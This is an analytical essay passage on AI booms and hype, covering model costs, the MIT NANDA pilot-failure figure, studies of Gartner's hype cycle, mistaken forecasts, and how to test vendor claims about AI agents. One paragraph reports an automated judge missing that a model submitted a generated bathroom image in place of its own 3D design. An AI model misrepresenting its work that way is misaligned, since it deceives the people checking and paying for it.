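Companies that used expert systems had to maintain the rules themselves, as Digital did with XCON. Companies that use a language model leave most of this work to its developer, which can spread the cost over millions of users.

Leading AI models are very expensive to develop and run. Carollo and colleagues write that initially training a single leading model can take tens of thousands of processors. Before that, researchers run many smaller experiments to find better methods, and after release the developer needs more processors to answer users' questions. Training GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million, according to Haigh. However, better methods are reducing the cost of reaching any given level of ability. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements make models three times as efficient every year.

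Customers still have to check the results. When Digital's engineers corrected one of XCON's rules, the correction applied to every later order, whereas correcting a language model's report usually fixes only that report.

Using another model as the checker does not yet solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance test and adjusted it to match human judgments of older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. For example, it did not detect that an attractive picture of a bathroom came from an image generator instead of the model's own 3D design.

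### Do 95% of pilots fail?

Critics of the boom most often quote a figure from NANDA, a project at MIT. In Senator's version, 95% of companies' trials of generative AI are failing. NANDA's 2025 report, *The GenAI Divide*, drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 business leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects. None of these was a random sample of companies.

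The 95% also depends on which organisations one counts. The report found that 60% of organisations had considered AI tools made for a specific task, 20% had tried one in a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. By these figures, a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. About 40% of organisations reported putting general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT to use.

NANDA counted a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. That is a reasonable standard for an investment, but a tool could work well and still not meet it. A company could also drop a good AI tool for managerial reasons, as happened to many of the early expert systems in Gill's study. NANDA's data are also from the first half of 2025, before any of the models in Epoch's tests existed.

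### Will the investment pay?

A technique can work and still lose its investors money. XCON saved Digital millions of dollars a year, while the makers of Lisp machines went out of business. Haigh expects investors in generative AI to lose money even if the technology fulfils its promises. Railroads transformed the United States, but European investors paid for far too many of them, and J. P. Morgan later bought up struggling lines cheaply. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By the time Haigh wrote, it had fallen out of the top 50, although its sales and profits had grown.

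Cheaper competition could have the same effect now as in the 1980s, when Sun's ordinary workstations ruined the Lisp machine makers without making AI any less useful. Today's expensive models compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mantell and Stewart report that the best of these was six or seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity tests. Carollo and colleagues found that less than 6% of the American businesses in one data set used platforms associated with open models, but that such models were gaining ground quickly among heavy users. If customers will accept a model that is half a year behind, the leading developers have little time to recover the cost of a new one.

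Cheap hardware is also one of three causes James Hendler gave for the AI winter of the 1980s, according to *NLP Meets the World*. Another was that researchers disowned successful expert systems. This has no obvious parallel today, when language models dominate research conferences. Hendler also blamed government cuts in the 1970s, which he thought took five to ten years to have their full effect. The present boom depends far more on private investors, who can withdraw much faster.

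A collapse would affect many more people than the failure of the Lisp machine makers did. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Furman's model suggests that if the construction stopped and the gains in AI share prices disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would not be a recession, though Furman stresses that this is only one model.

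### Senator's three endings

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technique falls short of inflated expectations, companies shut down their pilot projects and research money dries up, as he thinks happened with expert systems. In "realism", the boom fades slowly as people learn what the technique can do and use it as one component among others. In "explosion", the technique meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it far more likely than the other two, but he does not rule out an explosion. He was writing in 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, and the mathematical results of 2026 make an explosion more plausible than it was then.

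A technology can become widely used even if the people who first paid for it lose money or are disappointed. The internet changed the world but ruined many of its early investors. Expert systems disappointed their buyers, but rule-based processing became an ordinary part of database software. So even if language models become far more capable, the people who paid for the data centres could still lose their money.

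Senator also worries that competing companies might release powerful models before they understand the risks, and cause a disaster with a major loss of money or life. Expert systems hardly posed this danger. He expects that governments would respond with overly broad regulation and that funding for both research and applications would dry up. An AI winter could then follow because the technique was too powerful, even if it had met every expectation.

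## How much does past hype count against a present claim?

Sceptics often argue that today's AI will fade because earlier techniques that promised as much also faded. Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, are a good example. In 1996 the researcher Nwana warned that any information-based organisation that ignored them might be "committing commercial hara-kiri". By 1999 Nwana had conceded that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen remark that perhaps it was the companies that invested in agents that ruined themselves.

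The strongest argument from past hype is that hype is uninformative, rather than that it causes failure. People with something to sell promise a lot whether or not the technique is any good, so a buyer learns little from their promises. The buyer should instead consider how often such techniques have lasted, and expect the new one to do no better without specific evidence. The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion depends on the true success rate and on what else the buyer can find out.

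### How much hype changes the odds

An invented example shows how little hype matters by itself. Of 1,000 new techniques, 300 will last and 700 will fail. Promoters hype 80% of the lasting techniques and 90% of the failing ones. After five years, people still use 70% of the lasting techniques and 10% of the failing ones.

| What the buyer knows | Lasting techniques | Failing techniques | Chance of lasting |
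|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Promoters hyped it | 240 | 630 | 28% |
| Promoters did not hype it | 60 | 70 | 46% |
| People still use it after five years | 210 | 70 | 75% |
| People no longer use it after five years | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| Promoters hyped it and people still use it | 168 | 63 | 73% |

Hype lowers the chance of success only from 30% to 28% because it is almost as common among the successes as among the failures. Sustained use is seven times as common among successes as failures, so it raises the chance to 75%. If hype has no effect on whether people keep using a technique, as assumed in the last row, a buyer who knows the technique has stayed in use can almost ignore the hype.

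Hype would be strong evidence of failure if promoters rarely hyped techniques that lasted. If they had hyped only 40% of the lasting techniques, the chance that a hyped technique would last would fall to 120 out of 750, or 16%. But the history of computing suggests that successes attract plenty of hype. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that people had always sold computers with "futuristic hype", and that the industry eventually surpassed the overoptimistic early forecasts for graphics, databases and scientific computation. He adds that AI researchers' approaches conspicuously failed to deliver what their leaders had promised. A sceptic could therefore argue that AI deserves a lower starting estimate than the rest of computing, but would still have to decide which techniques count as AI.

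Whether a technique is still in use after five years is also an imperfect test. Neural networks would have failed it several times before they succeeded, and a company may keep a poor system because replacing it costs too much.

### What studies of the hype cycle found

Most attempts to find a success rate for hyped technologies start from the "hype cycle", a curve that Jackie Fenn of the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In it, expectations for a new technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and recover to a plateau as people learn to use it. Every year Gartner publishes charts that place dozens of technologies on the curve.

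David Gerard, a critic of blockchain projects, traces Gartner's hype curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful to a company's computer department. He did not measure this, and he did not assume that every technology would recover. Gerard complains that promoters of failing products now cite the curve as proof that success must follow. By 2018 Gartner had a category for technologies that would become obsolete before reaching the plateau.

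In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010), Steinert and Leifer examined Gartner's energy charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They tested the results for tidal power, solar panels and a method of generating electricity from gasified coal against the number of news articles and internet searches about each. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the firm to base it on a mathematical model. But three technologies are a small sample, and news articles and searches measure attention rather than success.

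Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's databases, and their results did not match the firm's reports. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with Gartner's model. The two papers are not fully independent, because Steinert worked on both.

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the Hype Cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became so common that people stopped noticing it; "emergent computing", which disappeared from public view; and speech recognition, which looked almost ready but needed decades more. After going through all seventeen annual charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted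 in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*).

In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, The Economist (2024) extended Mullany's work with more Gartner data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover.

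The success rate could be higher than one in five, because some technologies, such as cloud computing and social media, became widespread without a slump. Suppose both estimates describe the same 100 technologies. If the 20 that completed the cycle are the 40% of those in the trough that climbed out, then 50 fell in and 30 stayed there. The other 50 never had a slump, and the estimates don't show how many of them succeeded, so the share that lasted could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

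The data behind these figures are also weak. Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgment, and they mostly choose ones that already attract attention. With few unhyped technologies for comparison, the charts cannot show whether hype makes failure more likely. Gartner also sometimes drops a technology only to make room for newer ones, so a missing entry does not prove failure. Gerard notes that the smartphone first appeared in 2006, already recovering from a peak that no earlier chart had shown.

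Judging a technology by its label also misses places where its techniques were in use, such as the neural networks in banks' cheque readers and the rules in database software. The Economist's article counts AI among the technologies that had gone through hype and despair for decades without reaching the final stage. That is roughly true of the name "artificial intelligence" before the 2010s, but not of these techniques.

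In August 2024 Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI was past its peak of inflated expectations. Someone who knew only that the technology had entered the trough could use The Economist's estimate to give the technology a 40% chance of recovery. Evidence about what the models could do and who was using them would have been a much better guide.

### Mistaken forecasts in both directions

In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that in much less than 25 years people would have "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions" in organisations. He expected that within a decade machines would match the brain's ability to solve problems. He predicted that more people would then work as wheelbarrow pushers and mahouts (elephant drivers), and fewer as scientists and executives.

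Simon's deadline passed in 1985, during the expert-system boom, and even the best models of 2026 do not meet his description. He made this huge error despite being one of the most accomplished AI researchers of his time. He was closer to right in expecting machines to take on intellectual work before much manual work, since language models can now prove new theorems.

Some commentators made the opposite mistake between 2018 and 2020, when they forecast another AI winter. In *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, published in The Economist in 2020, Cross wrote that many people felt AI had failed to deliver after years of hype. He contrasted their disappointment with the accounting firm PwC's forecast that AI would add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Research interest was also declining that year, according to the magazine's later article on the hype cycle.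 No winter followed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and investment in AI soon grew far beyond its earlier level.

Some researchers were still worried about another AI winter when the new boom began. In *A Brief History of AI*, Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) reviewed two past winters to find ways of preventing another. The latest version of their paper is dated 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The boom did not prove them wrong, because they were asking how to avoid a winter, not predicting one.

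Sceptics also spoke too soon during the boom. In *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble*, Hiltzik (2024) argued that companies were finding AI's usefulness "elusive" and that developers still could not stop chatbots from making up answers. He was writing after a fall in the chip maker Nvidia's shares had cost its chief executive almost $10 billion in a day. Spending on AI has risen enormously since, and a fall in one company's share price was poor evidence about the technique.

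We can clearly tell that Simon was wrong because he said what machines would be able to do and by when. Many warnings of a bubble or a winter include neither, so the people who make them can keep saying that the collapse is just late. A few famous mistakes also cannot show whether enthusiasts or sceptics are wrong more often, since people tend to remember the most spectacular failures.

### Forgotten successes

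Mullany thinks people believe in the hype cycle partly because they are surrounded by successful technologies and easily forget the failures. They also unconsciously remember their past predictions as better than they were.

The AI effect often distorts the record in the opposite direction. People listing what promoters once called AI will think of expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project rather than the successes that lost the label. *NLP Meets the World* gives examples from language processing, including early search engines, spam filters and programs that turn scanned pages into searchable text.

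Dropping the AI label from successful techniques can greatly lower the apparent success rate. Suppose companies sell 100 techniques as AI and 30 of them last, but people stop using the label for 20 of those 30. A later historian who searches for the label will find 80 techniques, of which 10 lasted, so the success rate will appear to be 12.5% instead of 30%.

A researcher can avoid this by starting with a list made at the time and tracing every entry, even if its name has changed. Gill's follow-up of a 1987 catalogue came close to doing so. The survival rate it found, about a third, is better evidence about expert systems than their reputation is, but it is weak evidence about language models.

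### Testing a claim about AI agents

A buyer can usually learn more by examining a new product than by studying what happened to earlier products with the same label. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claimed in an interview that business applications would probably "all collapse" in the era of AI agents. He described these applications as databases with "a bunch of business logic" on top. He predicted that the logic would move to agents that could update many databases at once, and that companies would then start replacing the databases too. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen compare this claim with the agent hype of the 1990s, but say that the earlier disappointment proves nothing about the future.

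The comparison looks weaker if we describe the technique without the word "agent". Suppose a customer asks for a refund because a parcel came late. In an ordinary application, a programmer has written a rule that approves the refund if the parcel arrived after the promised date. In Nadella's version, a language model reads the customer's message and the company's policy, looks up the order, decides what to do and changes the records. The agents of the 1990s could not understand such a message well, so their failure is little evidence against this product. The history of expert systems, the forerunners of business rules, is more relevant.

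It also matters which part of the product is responsible for the improvement. Before a model can handle refunds, somebody has to connect the databases for orders, payments and deliveries, and correct the errors in them. Those connections might account for most of the improvement, as the new light sensor may have in Matsushita's fuzzy washing machine. To find out, a company could give the same connections to an ordinary program with a few rules and compare it with the model. Elkan similarly separated the features of a design when analyzing fuzzy controllers.

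A language model should be compared with a good ordinary program, and the comparison should include the staff's time. Suppose a company receives 10,000 refund requests. A rule-based program settles 8,000 and leaves 2,000 to employees, who spend five minutes on each, for a total of 10,000 minutes. A language model settles 9,500 and leaves 500, which take 2,500 minutes. But if employees also spend a minute checking each of the model's decisions, the total rises to 12,000 minutes, and the company was better off with the rules. If the model is reliable enough that they need to check only one decision in five, the total is 4,400 minutes, less than half of what the rules require. A vendor might naturally advertise the share of requests handled automatically, but that share is 95% at either level of checking.

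Nadella said Microsoft was seeing "quite high rates of wins" with its Dynamics business software and agents, but customers who buy a product may not still be using it five years later. A buyer should ask how many of the first customers have kept the agents running, what share of their work the agents do, and how many people maintain the instructions and connections. Digital had to change about half of XCON's rules every year. A language model might need less upkeep because it can read a revised policy, but the company would have to retest it whenever the policy or the model changed. Customers who started when Nadella made his claim will not reach the five-year mark until December 2029.

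Finally, the buyer should consider who gains from the name. Microsoft sells agents, and would profit if companies bought them to replace other firms' applications. It also sells business applications, so Nadella was predicting trouble for some of Microsoft's own products, which makes his claim a little more credible than ordinary advertising. But he would have had good reason to promote agents whether or not they were about to replace everything else, so his confidence should change a buyer's estimate very little.
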